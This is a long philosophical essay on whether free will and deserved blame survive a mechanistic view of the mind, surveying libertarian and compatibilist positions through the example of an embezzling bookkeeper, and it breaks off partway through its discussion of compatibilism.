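# Free will and deserved blame in a mechanistic picture of the mind: retain, revise or eliminate?

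## The problem and the vocabulary it needs

In philosophy, free will is the control over action that moral responsibility requires, whatever that control turns out to be. People mostly assume that normal adults have it, and they blame, thank, punish and reward one another accordingly. The problem of free will is whether that assumption is consistent with a full account of where human actions come from. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Greek and Roman philosophers worried about causes, medieval writers about a God who knows in advance what everyone will do, and the rise of modern science turned the debate back to causes.

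According to *free will skepticism*, a topic summary in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, most philosophers believe that almost all normal human beings have free will, and a minority are sceptics. Many philosophers nevertheless suspect that ordinary talk about freedom and what people deserve assumes a power to choose that neither physics nor neuroscience gives reason to believe in. They disagree about whether to keep the concepts, change them, drop them, or go on believing in free will even though the belief is false.

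### One theft, two descriptions

Ruth keeps the books for a small building firm. She wants a better car, and over three weeks she works out how to take £9,000 from the firm to buy one. She considers asking the owner for a loan but decides against it because he might refuse. She knows that the money is customers' deposits and that taking it is wrong. On a Friday when the owner is away, she moves the money to her own account and alters the ledger. Nobody has threatened her, and she is not ill, addicted or desperate. When the owner finds out, he is furious, and most people would say that Ruth deserves his anger.

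The same Friday can also be described in physical terms. Light from a screen reaches Ruth's retinas. Activity spreads through networks of neurons whose connections have changed over the past three weeks. Signals travel down her spinal cord, muscles in her forearm contract, and a key goes down. Each of these events has physical causes, which have causes in turn, including the state of her brain the night before, her schooling, her genes, and eventually things that happened before she was born. No scientist could write out this chain for a real theft, but the claim is only that the chain exists and that nothing non-physical interrupts it.

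Someone who accepts the second description loses less than it may seem. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, wrote a similar pair of stories for a survey. In one, neuroscientists on a distant planet have discovered that chemical reactions and neural processes completely cause every decision its inhabitants make. In the other, psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause these decisions, and that genes and upbringing completely cause the thoughts, desires and plans. Causation is equally strict in both stories, yet his participants reacted to them very differently. Only the neural story leaves out the agents' reasons, which makes it easy to conclude that the reasons do nothing. Philosophers call this belief bypassing. It holds that if determinism is true, a person's beliefs, desires and deliberation make no difference to what the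 person does.

The chain of causes behind Ruth's theft need not bypass her mental states. If her plan consists of activity in her brain, then the plan caused the theft just as surely as her neurons did. Some philosophers argue that when an act has a sufficient physical cause, a distinct mental cause contributes nothing, but their argument doesn't depend on determinism. Nahmias admits that even philosophers find it hard to fit mental causes into a neurobiological picture. Ruth also still knew what she was doing, and nobody forced her.

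Two other things look less secure. One is whether Ruth had alternatives, meaning that she could have left the money alone given everything that was true of the world on Friday morning. The other is whether she was the source of the act, since its causes run back through her to things she had no hand in. Incompatibilists, who hold that no one has free will if determinism is true, disagree about which of these losses takes free will away. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true, so on their view Ruth can be responsible without whatever she has lost.

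### Determinism, mechanism and chance

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. In one of Nahmias's other survey questions, a woman decides to steal a necklace, and the universe is re-created over and over from the same initial conditions and with the same laws. If determinism is true, she steals the necklace every time.

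In symbols, with P₀ for the complete past state of the world, L for the laws, P for the present state and □ for "necessarily", determinism implies

□[(P₀ ∧ L) → P]

and it does not imply □P. The past and the laws together guarantee the theft, but the past might have been different, and then the theft might not have happened. This is why determinism differs from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. In a deterministic world Ruth's deliberation is one of the things on which the outcome depends. Had she thought better of it, the money would have stayed where it was.

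Determinism is also different from predictability. Laplace encouraged people to confuse the two by picturing an intelligence that calculates the whole future from the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, later mathematics showed that no finite intelligence could have the computing power to do this in a world like ours, and that even an infinite one could not if it were part of that world. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so a fully determined process can look random. We therefore can't tell whether earlier events determined Ruth's theft from the fact that nobody could have predicted it.

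Indeterminism, the denial of determinism, is the view that the past and the laws leave at least some later events open. Quantum mechanics has not settled whether this view is true, and the question may stay open. The theory gives only a probability that a radium atom will decay within a given time, but its basic equation, Schrödinger's, is normally taken to be deterministic. Chance enters only if something interrupts the evolution that the equation describes, and physicists and philosophers disagree about whether anything does. In 1952 David Bohm worked out a deterministic version of non-relativistic quantum mechanics that matches the predictions of the standard one, though nobody has yet extended it satisfactorily to the field theories of modern particle physics.

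The worry behind Ruth's case comes from mechanism, the thesis that physical processes in the brain and body wholly produce human choices, whether or not those processes are deterministic. Someone can be sure that atoms decay by chance and still be a mechanist about Ruth. Philosophers can therefore examine the worry without waiting for physicists to settle whether determinism is true.

Chance in physics gives such a person little comfort, for several reasons. One is that it may never affect choices. The philosopher Ted Honderich, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), uses the phrase "determinism-where-it-matters" for the view that cause and effect govern ordinary choices and even ordinary electrochemical activity in the brain, whatever particles do. The encyclopedia's entry on determinism supports the same conclusion with a deliberately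 unrealistic example. If particles popped into existence without a cause, but only once in a thousand years across a vast region of space, determinism would be strictly false, but anyone who feared for free will would have no reason to feel better.

Suppose instead that chance does reach the brain, and a random event at a synapse tipped Ruth towards the theft. If someone re-ran the universe many times, she would sometimes leave the money alone, so in one sense she has alternatives again. But physical processes still produced her choice, and the only difference is that one of them was random. It is not obvious how that randomness gives Ruth more control. Libertarians, who combine incompatibilism with the claim that people do have free will, have several answers to this problem. (The name has nothing to do with the political doctrine.) Sceptics about free will have also responded to changes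 in physics. Few now defend hard determinism, the older view that determinism is true and rules out free will. Most prefer arguments that work whether or not determinism is true.

Mechanism is also disputed. *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will* (Dupré, 1995) rejects its central assumption, the "causal completeness" of the physical order, and proposes that human beings are sources of causal order. If Dupré is right, the traditional problem disappears, as he says. But his solution requires accepting that ordinary human conduct lacks complete physical causes, and most of the positions below try to do without that claim.

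### Four ways of being responsible

"Ruth is responsible for the missing money" can mean at least four things, and mechanism threatens them very unequally.

It can mean only that she caused the loss. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply blame, since a software fault could have caused the same loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the examples of a young child, who can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility, and an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect.

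Calling Ruth responsible for the theft can mean that it reflects the kind of person she is. Philosophers call this attributability. Ruth weighed a car against other people's deposits and preferred the car, which shows something about what she values. The same keystrokes made under hypnosis would not show this. Gary Watson, who drew the contrast between attributability and accountability, thought such judgements central to ethical life. Susan Wolf had earlier argued that they are superficial when a traumatic childhood has shaped the person's values, because they leave out how the person came to have those values.

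Ruth is responsible in a further sense, answerability, if other people can properly ask her for her reasons. It makes sense to ask her "Why did you do it?" and "Did you think it was right?" because the theft came from her capacity to judge what is worth doing. It would be pointless to ask the software. A mechanist can ask Ruth these questions too, because her attempt to answer may change how she behaves even if that attempt is a physical process.

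Holding Ruth accountable goes further than asking her questions. The owner demands honesty of her and responds to her dishonesty with resentment, dismissal and perhaps a call to the police. These responses hurt her, so they need to be fair to her in a way that a mere opinion about her character does not. Some justifications for them are forward-looking, since dismissal protects the firm and prosecution may deter the next bookkeeper. A backward-looking justification is that she deserves these responses because of the theft alone.

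Most of the current debate uses the definition of this backward-looking idea given by Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic. Someone is responsible for an action in the basic desert sense if the action is hers in such a way that she would deserve blame if she understood that it was wrong, and praise if she understood that it was exemplary. The desert is basic because she would deserve the blame or praise "just because she has performed the action, given an understanding of its moral status". It does not depend on the good consequences of blaming or praising her, or on rules that people have agreed to or could reasonably agree to.

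The encyclopedia's entry on scepticism describes a test for basic desert in which an all-knowing judge deals with people after they have died. Nothing the judge does to Ruth can deter anyone, protect anyone or improve her, so only basic desert could make it right to treat her even slightly worse than her honest colleague.

Most of the dispute over free will concerns basic desert because sceptics can accept nearly everything else. Pereboom can accept that Ruth caused the loss and that her employer may call her to account. He defends answerability himself, arguing that it protects people, helps to repair relationships and improves the wrongdoer. Even a good argument that Ruth acted for reasons therefore does not count against his view. Nor does an argument against basic desert show that she should keep her job. Still, much of our practice seems to rest on basic desert. According to the Open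 Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, courts consider consequences in sentencing, but the justification for imprisonment is largely that the offender deserves it.

Some philosophers divide the subject differently. Manuel Vargas, a revisionist, thinks the division between forward-looking and backward-looking grounds is too simple. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that the three senses in his title are distinct and that a complete theory needs all of them. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, defends a single unified account. Which of them is right matters little for the question of free will. Rudy-Hiller, in *It’s (almost) all about desert*, argues that the most basic of five fault lines Shoemaker finds in the study of responsibility concerns the role of deserved harm. That seems right for Ruth's case at least. Two people can agree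 on every fact about her, and that she must answer for what she did, and still disagree about whether her suffering for it would be fitting in itself.

### Whales, witches and phlogiston

If the ordinary concept of free will contains a mistake, we could correct the concept or conclude that free will does not exist. History has precedents for both. People once believed that whales were fish. When they learned otherwise, they kept the word "whale" and reclassified the animals as mammals. Chemists once supposed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, but later concluded that there was no such substance. We likewise say that there are no witches, rather than that witches exist but lack magical powers.

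Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, uses these examples from the philosopher Shaun Nichols to set out the choice about free will. We can respond to an error in a concept in three ways. Retention means keeping the concept as it is, on the grounds that the error doesn't matter. Revision means changing the concept but keeping the word. Elimination means concluding that nothing fits the concept. The whale is strictly a case of revision, although a whaler who never cared what kind of animal he was hunting might say that his concept had needed no change. Retention and revision are the two forms of preservationism, the claim that free will exists even if people hold false beliefs about it.

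The witch is perhaps the most useful comparison, because it shows how little elimination has to remove. The women whom courts convicted of witchcraft were real, and some of them may have wished their neighbours harm. But the power that the charge presupposed did not exist, and without it the punishment had no justification. Similarly, an eliminativist about free will says that Ruth exists and that she planned and carried out the theft, but lacked the kind of control that would make her deserve to suffer for it. A preservationist replies that Ruth's control is more like the whale, which existed all along although people had a wrong theory of it. Which comparison fits depends partly on how words get their reference, and Caruso argues that free will is like witchcraft even on a generous account of reference.

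All this assumes that there is an error to respond to, which many philosophers deny. Surveys have found that ordinary people's judgements vary with how researchers describe the case. Sceptics also disagree about how deep the error goes. Some think the power that basic desert requires is incoherent, so nothing could have it. Others think it is possible, as phlogiston was, but that our best theories of the world give us reason to think we lack it.

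The main positions differ on both points, as follows.

| Position | Does the ordinary concept contain an error? | What its defenders propose |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarianism | No. Free will requires indeterminism, and people have it | Keep the concept and explain how undetermined choices can be under the agent's control |
| Compatibilism | Usually no. Some allow that people hold false beliefs about free will but deny that these matter | Keep the concept, and rest it on capacities such as recognising reasons and acting on them |
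| P. F. Strawson's theory of the reactive attitudes | No, or none that determinism could expose. Resentment and gratitude respond to the good or ill will that people show | Keep the practice of holding people responsible, without a metaphysical foundation |
| Revisionism (Vargas) | Yes | Change the concept, keep the word, and justify the practice by the way it helps people become better moral agents |
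| Hard incompatibilism (Pereboom) | Yes. People lack the free will that basic desert needs, whether or not determinism is true | Give up basic desert and keep the forms of responsibility that do not need it |
| Illusionism | Yes | Leave the false belief in place, because people are better off with it |

Illusionists agree with eliminativists that free will and deserved blame don't exist, but they agree with defenders of ordinary practice that people should go on believing in them. This combination is unusual, since rejecting something like phlogiston normally means recommending that people stop believing in it.

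## Libertarianism: free will through indeterminism, and the problem of luck

Libertarians hold that a free choice must stay open until the agent makes it, and that the agent must be its source. Indeterminism would leave Ruth's choice open, but it would not by itself make her the source of the theft, and libertarians disagree about what would.

Event-causal libertarians say that Ruth's own desires and beliefs cause her choice without guaranteeing it. Agent-causal libertarians say that Ruth herself causes it, in a way that does not reduce to causation by her desires and beliefs. A smaller group, which includes Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann, holds that free actions need no cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, noncausal theories have trouble explaining what control is. Someone could stimulate a person's brain and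 produce an event with exactly the inner feel or intention these theories require, but the person stimulated would hardly be in control of it.

### Kane: choices that form a character

The most widely discussed event-causal theory is Robert Kane's, although he now rejects the label. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) concedes that many kinds of freedom, such as freedom from coercion and compulsion, are compatible with determinism. He wants a further power, the power to be the ultimate creator of one's own purposes. He says that a person is ultimately responsible for an act only if they are responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive for it.

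Suppose Ruth's greed was a sufficient cause of the theft. Then she is responsible for the theft only if she is at least partly responsible for being greedy, because of things she did earlier. If those things had sufficient causes too, she must also be responsible for these causes, and so on without end. The regress stops only if some of her acts had no sufficient cause. Kane calls such acts self-forming actions.

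The theft itself need not be a self-forming action. Ruth may have been unable to do anything else on Friday, given what she had become, and Kane would still hold her responsible if undetermined choices of her own had made her that way. This lets him accept that character determines much of what people do, but he may not be entitled to accept it. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* presents an argument that his naturalistic picture of the brain implies that all choices are undetermined, which would leave no distinction between self-forming and other actions.

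Kane's main example of a self-forming action is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to get help, out of conscience, and walking on, out of ambition. Kane suggests that this conflict stirs up chaos in her brain, which makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in her neurons. Whether brains work like this is a question for neuroscience. He then pictures two connected networks of neurons, one receiving her moral reasons for stopping and the other her reasons for going on. Each network creates noise that hinders the other. She chooses when one network reaches a threshold of activation despite the noise.

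Kane treats indeterminism as an obstacle within an agent's effort. He compares it to background noise that distracts someone solving a mathematical problem. If she solves it anyway, she deserves credit, even though her success was uncertain. He applies the same reasoning to blame. A husband brings his arm down on his wife's favourite glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves make it uncertain whether the glass will break. If it does, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance.

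The husband wants only to break the table, so if he fails, his failure is mere chance, but the businesswoman wants both to help and to go on. Kane therefore says that she is making two efforts at once, one towards each choice. Whichever choice she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses at the time. Her choice also settles which of her motives she will act on in future, and so helps form her character.

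Critics most dislike the double effort, because it seems irrational to try to make two choices that one knows to be incompatible. Kane replies that the brain processes many things in parallel and that people facing such choices are of two minds. But the brain's ability to work on two tasks at once does not show that a person can sensibly try to complete both when completing one rules out the other. The philosopher Leigh Vicens has proposed a version of Kane's theory without the double effort, in which it is undetermined which of two reasons the agent selects. The reply *Kane is Not Able* expresses doubt that her version makes event-causal libertarianism intelligible.

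A more serious difficulty is that the businesswoman's efforts can make her responsible for her choice only if she makes them freely, just as the husband is to blame for the broken table because he freely tried to break it. Kane answers that earlier free choices have shaped her efforts, and that people generally endorse what their efforts produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that endorsing a result afterwards cannot make someone responsible for what came before it, and that no earlier free choices lie behind a person's first self-forming action. Kane introduced self-forming actions to stop a regress, but the regress seems to start again with the efforts behind them.

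### Balaguer: an open empirical question

Mark Balaguer's theory does not require a double effort. In *Libertarianism*, he starts with what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for several options, has no conscious belief about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. People make such decisions several times a day, for example when choosing between eggs and cereal, and sometimes about things that change their lives. Because Balaguer defines torn decisions by how they feel, we know that they exist, but whether any of them are undetermined is a scientific question.

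Balaguer's example is Ralph, who is completely torn between chocolate pie and apple pie and orders chocolate. An unconscious compulsion, or an earlier brain event unconnected with Ralph's reasons, might have made this outcome certain, or 80 per cent likely. Or the probabilities at the moment of choice might have been about even, matching Ralph's neutrality, with nothing else significantly influencing which pie he chose. Balaguer argues that in this last case Ralph controlled the choice, because it was a conscious, intentional act that flowed from his reasons, and nothing outside those reasons made him do it. On this view, indeterminism helps Ralph control the choice by ruling out causes other than his reasons.

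If Balaguer is right, a materialist can be a libertarian, since Ralph's decision can be an event in his brain. But this gives Ralph little control. His reasons leave his options tied, and Balaguer himself says that the rational thing to do then is to pick arbitrarily. That seems a fair description of ordering pie, though it is harder to accept as the basis for saying that Ruth deserves prison. Balaguer replies that there are several kinds of responsibility, that torn decisions give us one worth having, and that which kind counts as "real" depends only on what ordinary people mean by the word. He says the same about what "justifies" punishment. But Ruth could grant all of this and still ask why she should suffer for a choice that her reasons left evenly balanced.

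### Agents as causes

Agent-causal libertarians think Ruth's freedom requires more than a choice that happens to break a tie. They hold that an agent is a substance, a thing that persists through time, and that when she acts freely she is an uncaused cause of her decision. In Timothy O'Connor's version, only the agent causes her intention, and her desire explains the decision because she forms the intention in order to satisfy that desire. In Randolph Clarke's version, the agent and her reasons both cause the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such a view with Leo, who is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. His reasons for each option give that option some chance of coming about, but neither decision will occur unless Leo himself causes it.

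This makes the agent literally the source of her choice, but it requires a kind of causation that many philosophers find mysterious. We say that the sun causes sunburn, but most people would explain this in terms of events, such as radiation striking skin. Some recent defenders reply that causation by substances is fundamental everywhere in nature, so agents are no exception. This is awkward, because an electron may then be as much an undetermined source of what it does as Ruth is.

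Agent-causation may also fit badly with physics. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, considers a large class of possible actions whose physical components each have a probability of about 0.32. Probabilistic laws predict that about 32 per cent of these components will occur. If agents freely settle whether each one occurs, over and above the physical events, it would be a wild coincidence for the total always to be near 32 per cent. Agents' choices could instead depart from the expected frequencies, but we have no evidence that they do.

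### The replayed decision

Peter van Inwagen believes in free will but thinks it a mystery, and one of his thought experiments shows why. Suppose that God returns the universe to its state just before Ruth's choice and lets it run again, many times. To use invented figures, she takes the money in 5 of the first 10 replays, 34 of the first 100, 307 of the first 1,000 and 3,004 of the first 10,000. Anyone watching would conclude that she has a 30 per cent chance of taking it in the next replay, and that no further fact about her could improve the prediction. Ruth's original choice was one more run from the same starting point, so it seems to have been a matter of chance that she stole. Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes van Inwagen's own version, in which Alice tells the truth in 493 of 1,001 replays and lies in the other 508.

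The replay argument gets much of its force from the stable percentage. *The replay argument against agential control* (Pruss 2022) lists a stable percentage as one of three possible results of a long series of replays. In another, Ruth takes the money every time, which would suggest that something determined her choice. In the third, the proportion never settles, and it is not clear why that would look any more like control. If no set of figures could make a choice look controlled, we can't infer from the figures alone that control is missing.

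Balaguer replies more directly that Ralph makes the choice in every replay, and that a man torn between two pies would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. That is true, but tossing a coin in each replay would produce the same mix of outcomes. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish undetermined choices from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would count as free. Balaguer can point out that a coin toss is not a conscious act. This shows that Ralph makes the choice, but leaves open whether he controls which pie he chooses any more than a coin controls how it lands.

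Kane thinks that chance can reduce control without reducing responsibility. He imagines three assassins whose unsteady arms give them a 50, an 80 and a 100 per cent chance of hitting their targets. All three succeed, and it would be absurd to sentence them to 50, 80 and 100 years. He adds that people can control what they do with their arms without controlling individual neurons. The example is convincing, but each assassin had already decided to kill, and chance affected only whether the attempt succeeded. For the businesswoman, chance comes in while she is deciding, so Kane still needs the double effort to extend the comparison to her.

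Dwayne Moore develops the point about neurons, arguing that if Ruth's choice is nothing more than a physical event, she lacks control over the undetermined physical events that produce it. John Lemos has defended Kane by appealing to standards of control that compatibilists use, and *Lemos on the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* is a reply to him. Even if Lemos's defence works, a libertarian who borrows the compatibilist's account of control has to explain why Ruth would lack that control in a deterministic world.

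### Two worlds that differ only in the choice

Mele's influential version of the luck objection uses two possible worlds rather than repetition and percentages. At three o'clock, Ruth decides to take the money in one world and to leave it in the other. The worlds are identical until that moment, so in both she has the same character, desires and thoughts, and is trying equally hard to resist. Nothing about her before three o'clock accounts for the difference between the worlds. The difference therefore looks like luck, and it seems unfair to blame her in one world for a decision she avoided in the other only by luck.

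Mele posed "present luck" as a problem for libertarians to solve, and offered a solution himself. Many writers treat it as his argument against libertarianism, a misreading that Kearns and Mele correct.

Kane once replied that the two worlds cannot be identical. If the strength of Ruth's effort is indeterminate, like the position of a particle, then there is no such thing as exactly the same effort in both. Critics answered that the objection works just as well if the worlds are only as similar as the indeterminacy allows. This seems right, because the difference in outcome is no easier to explain when the worlds are nearly identical than when they are exactly identical.

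Christopher Franklin argues that something about Ruth does account for the difference. In the world where she steals, her desire for the car raised the probability of stealing and caused her to steal, and in the other world her desire to act rightly did the same for honesty. He concludes that we can explain both what she does in each world and why she does that rather than the alternative. This makes her choice intelligible in a way that a random twitch is not, which counts for something. But she has both desires in both worlds, so Franklin has to accept that an explanation can be good enough for responsibility even though it leaves unexplained why one desire prevailed over the other. *The luck argument against event-causal libertarianism* disputes three of the four responses that Franklin gave in 2011 to different forms of the objection.

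Mele's own solution appeals to Ruth's past. What people do affects the odds of what they will do later, so an adult who has often given in to temptation may be responsible for the high probability that she will give in again. People make their earliest free choices as young children, when they have little responsibility for anything. Mele imagines a small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy. It would be odd to deny him all credit just because he might have snatched it. Responsibility then builds up slowly from such choices. In *Two Libertarian Theories*, Mele (2017) recommends his own "daring" view to event-causal libertarians over Kane's.

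This solution reduces luck but doesn't eliminate it. The boy is supposed to deserve only a little credit, but the objector thinks he deserves none, and every later choice adds another undetermined moment. Ruth's odds on Friday depended on what she had done before, which depended on earlier odds, back to a few childhood choices that could have gone either way. Mele may be right that this is enough for some responsibility, but it is much less obvious that small amounts of credit and blame for a child's choices can add up to an adult deserving years in prison.

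Even if libertarians solved the problem of luck, they would still have to explain how indeterminism gives Ruth more control, since her reasons can cause her choice in a deterministic world too. Franklin and Kane answer that it gives her an opportunity to do otherwise. Pereboom used to reply that indeterminism alone adds nothing, but he now accepts an argument of Franklin's against this principle. Pereboom thinks that an agent-cause lacks the control that basic desert requires if the past determines it, but might have that control if the past does not. In that case indeterminism does make a difference. This concession helps Kane only to a limited extent, because it concerns agents who are themselves causes.

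A similar dispute concerns a paper by Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who defend libertarian free will against the luck objection. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* credits them with useful arguments but denies that an open future makes people more responsible than they would be under determinism. It points out that, on Potter and Mitchell's own account, control by the whole agent emerges only when something constrains the indeterminism at lower levels.

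### The disappearing agent

Pereboom thinks the two-worlds argument misses the deepest problem for event-causal libertarians. Suppose the businesswoman's moral and self-interested motives are equally strong. On an event-causal theory, only events such as her having these motives can cause her decision, and they make each decision equally likely. These events don't settle which decision she makes, and nothing else can, so she doesn't settle it either. In Pereboom's metaphor, the agent disappears at the point where we expect her to act. He says the same problem arises when the motives are unequal but still leave the outcome open.

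Pereboom uses "settling" which action occurs to mean determining which one occurs and making the difference between them. An agent-cause could do this, because she could cause one decision rather than the other. So Pereboom thinks that agent-causation would avoid both this objection and the problem of luck, but he sees no reason to believe in it. Other philosophers think that the problem of luck would remain. Leo causes a decision to tell the truth in one world and a decision to lie in another with exactly the same past, and they think this difference needs explaining as much as Ruth's does. A defender of agent-causation can reply that the difference simply consists in Leo's exercising his free will differently, but that will satisfy only someone who already accepts that agent-causation is free will.

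Clarke and Balaguer offer a simpler answer for the event-causal theory. They say the decision itself settles what the agent decides. Nothing earlier settles this, because the decision is undetermined, and once the agent has decided there is nothing left to settle. Pereboom replies that a decision does not cause itself. If controlling something means causing it, as event-causal libertarians usually say, then the occurrence of a decision does not show that anyone controlled which decision it was. To keep the simpler answer, event-causal libertarians would have to accept that some control is not causal, and they would then face the same difficulties as Ginet and McCann.

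Mele objects that Pereboom overlooks how we talk about agents. We say that a basketball player sinks free throws, not that his beliefs and intentions do. Pereboom agrees about the language but replies that an event-causal theorist must still hold that events do all the causing. Franklin, building on a suggestion of David Velleman's, argues that a desire to act on the best reasons can play the agent's role. Pereboom replies that this desire does not favour either option when the reasons for each are equally good. Franklin maintains in his book that the objection fails, but its chapter *The Limits of Event-Causal Libertarianism* (2018) also questions the assumption that an agent's role in action reduces to that of her mental states. The debate has since narrowed to what settling is, the main target of *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (Mele 2024).

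Čeč (2017), in *The Disappearing Agent*, recommends that event-causal libertarians reject the objection's picture of the self and admit that torn decisions remain somewhat arbitrary. This may be their most candid reply. The admission does little to weaken the claim that people act for their own reasons in an open world, but it seriously weakens any claim that Ruth deserves to suffer, because the arbitrary part of her decision is what made her a thief.

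### Evidence for the right kind of indeterminism

None of these objections depends on whether human choices are undetermined, a question Vargas raises separately. He argues that a theory of responsibility must be naturalistically plausible, meaning that it has something in its favour beyond consistency with the known facts. Kane's theory is consistent with those facts, but it is true only if indeterminism occurs in the brain at the moment of choice and affects which choice the person makes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little evidence for or against this. Vargas thinks agent-causal theories are even less plausible, since they need an additional kind of causation.

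Vargas (2009) argues in *Revisionism about Free Will* that the lack of evidence is also a moral problem, because blame and punishment hurt people. If they are fair only when certain undetermined events occur in the offender's brain, and nobody has good reason to think such events occur, then a court that imprisons Ruth because it believes she deserves it is harming her while only guessing that the punishment is fair.

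Some libertarians answer that experience is evidence of indeterminism. When we decide, it seems to us that we could decide either way, and O'Connor, among others, takes this seriously. Critics find it incredible that we could learn about the laws of physics from how a choice feels. This objection is slightly too strong, since someone who experiences falling can infer that the laws of nature permit falling. But falling looks and feels different from standing still, whereas an undetermined choice might feel exactly like a determined one.

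Van Inwagen offers a moral argument instead. We have good reason to believe that people are sometimes responsible for what they do, responsibility requires free will, and free will requires indeterminism, so we have good reason to believe in indeterminism. Although Balaguer is a libertarian, he rejects both this argument and the appeal to intuition. He says that if responsibility depended on a controversial thesis of subatomic physics, we would have no reason to be confident that anyone is responsible until physicists had settled it. He grants that there are no good arguments that people have libertarian freedom and defends it as an open empirical hypothesis. This is an honest answer to Vargas, but it accepts his main point, since an open hypothesis may be worth investigating and still not be enough to justify punishing someone.

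Maria Sekatskaya argues that even good evidence for indeterminism would leave libertarians with a problem. According to Moore's review of her paper, she imagines two women with indistinguishable inner lives. Deterministic brain processes have always produced Carol's decisions, while indeterministic ones produce Linda's. Everyone praises and blames the two women equally, but on the event-causal view only Linda is responsible. Iunusov (2025), in another review, finds the argument correct and suggests that libertarians might say they have been defending this sort of discrimination all along. They would then have to tell Carol's victims that Carol deserves no blame and Linda's victims that Linda does, although both women did the same things for the same reasons.

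## Compatibilism: free will as a capacity that mechanism leaves intact

Compatibilists think Ruth's freedom lies in capacities that she has even if physical causes fully explain everything her brain does, such as the capacity to see that the money belonged to other people and to leave it alone for that reason. If they are right, blaming her doesn't require finding indeterminism in her brain. But they must first answer the argument that, in a deterministic world, she was unable to leave the money alone.

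### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, imagines a judge who can stop an execution by raising his right hand at a certain moment. He thinks it over calmly, nobody restrains or pressures him, and he keeps his hand down. As before, P₀ stands for a past state of the world, here before the judge's birth, L for the laws, and P for the state of the world at the moment in question. The argument runs as follows.

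1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, P would have been false.
3. If step 2 is true and the judge could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
4. If he could have made P false, and P₀ and L together entail P, he could have made the conjunction of P₀ and L false.
5. If he could have made that conjunction false, he could have made L false.
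6. He could not have made L false.
7. So if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

Step 1 follows from the definition of determinism, and step 4 holds because anything that would make P false would also make false whatever entails P. Van Inwagen supports step 5 with an example. Suppose that the English defeated the Armada in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He can make this pair of claims false only by going to Alaska, since nothing he does now can affect the Armada. For step 6, he argues that a proposition isn't a law if a person can make it false. He imagines a physicist who could build a machine that accelerates protons to twice the speed of light, but never builds it. In this case nothing ever travels faster than light, but that isn't a law, because someone could have carried out an experiment that refuted it.

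A parallel argument applies to Ruth and the money. Van Inwagen later restated the reasoning in terms of choice, in a version that Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, describe as the most widely discussed. Let Np mean that p is true and nobody has ever had a choice about it. Rule Alpha allows us to infer Np from □p. Rule Beta allows us to infer Nq from Np and N(p → q). If P now says that Ruth took the money, the argument is short:

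1. □[P₀ → (L → P)], from determinism
2. N[P₀ → (L → P)], from 1 by Alpha
3. NP₀, because nobody has a choice about the distant past
4. N(L → P), from 2 and 3 by Beta
5. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws
6. NP, from 4 and 5 by Beta

Beta is invalid as van Inwagen first stated it. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that the two rules together imply that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about their conjunction. A coin that nobody tosses, but somebody could have, is a counterexample. Nobody has a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody can make a coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. But whoever could have tossed it had a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails. Van Inwagen responded by reinterpreting N, so compatibilists still need to say what is wrong with the argument.

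### What Ruth could have done

*Nihil Obstat* (Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, 2020) summarises David Lewis's reply, which distinguishes two abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose determinism is true and the judge's hand stays down. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been slightly different. Lewis thinks that a small "divergence miracle", an event contrary to the actual laws, would have happened beforehand. The judge would not have performed or caused this miracle. So, on Lewis's view, he was able to raise his hand, and one of the actual laws would not have held if he had, but he was not able to break a law, as he would be if he could throw a stone faster than light.

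"He could have made L false" is therefore ambiguous. On the weaker reading, it means only that L would have been false had he raised his hand, and step 6 is wrong. On the stronger reading, it means that his act itself, or something it caused, would have broken a law. Step 5 is then wrong, because raising his hand conflicts with the past and the laws taken together but not with the laws alone. Šuster's *Arguing about Free Will* applies the same distinction to the later version of the argument. On the weaker reading Lewis denies that the laws are unavoidable, and on the stronger one he rejects Beta.

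Lewis shows that compatibilists need not credit people with magical powers, but he assumes that the judge has the weaker ability. Cyr and Gilley think this assumption is a significant drawback, because we normally take the laws to limit what we can do. Compatibilists who say that the past, rather than the laws, would have been different face a similar problem. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee argues that Lewis's own view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we can perform miracles. She recommends a broadly conditional account of abilities to solve this problem.

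G. E. Moore proposed a simple account of that kind in 1912. On his account, "Ruth could have left the money alone" means that she would have left it alone if she had chosen to, which can be true in a deterministic world. But suppose a hypnotist has made someone unable to want to go for a walk. He would go if he wanted to, but Bondi Knowles (2025) points out in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that he isn't free to go, because he isn't free to want to.

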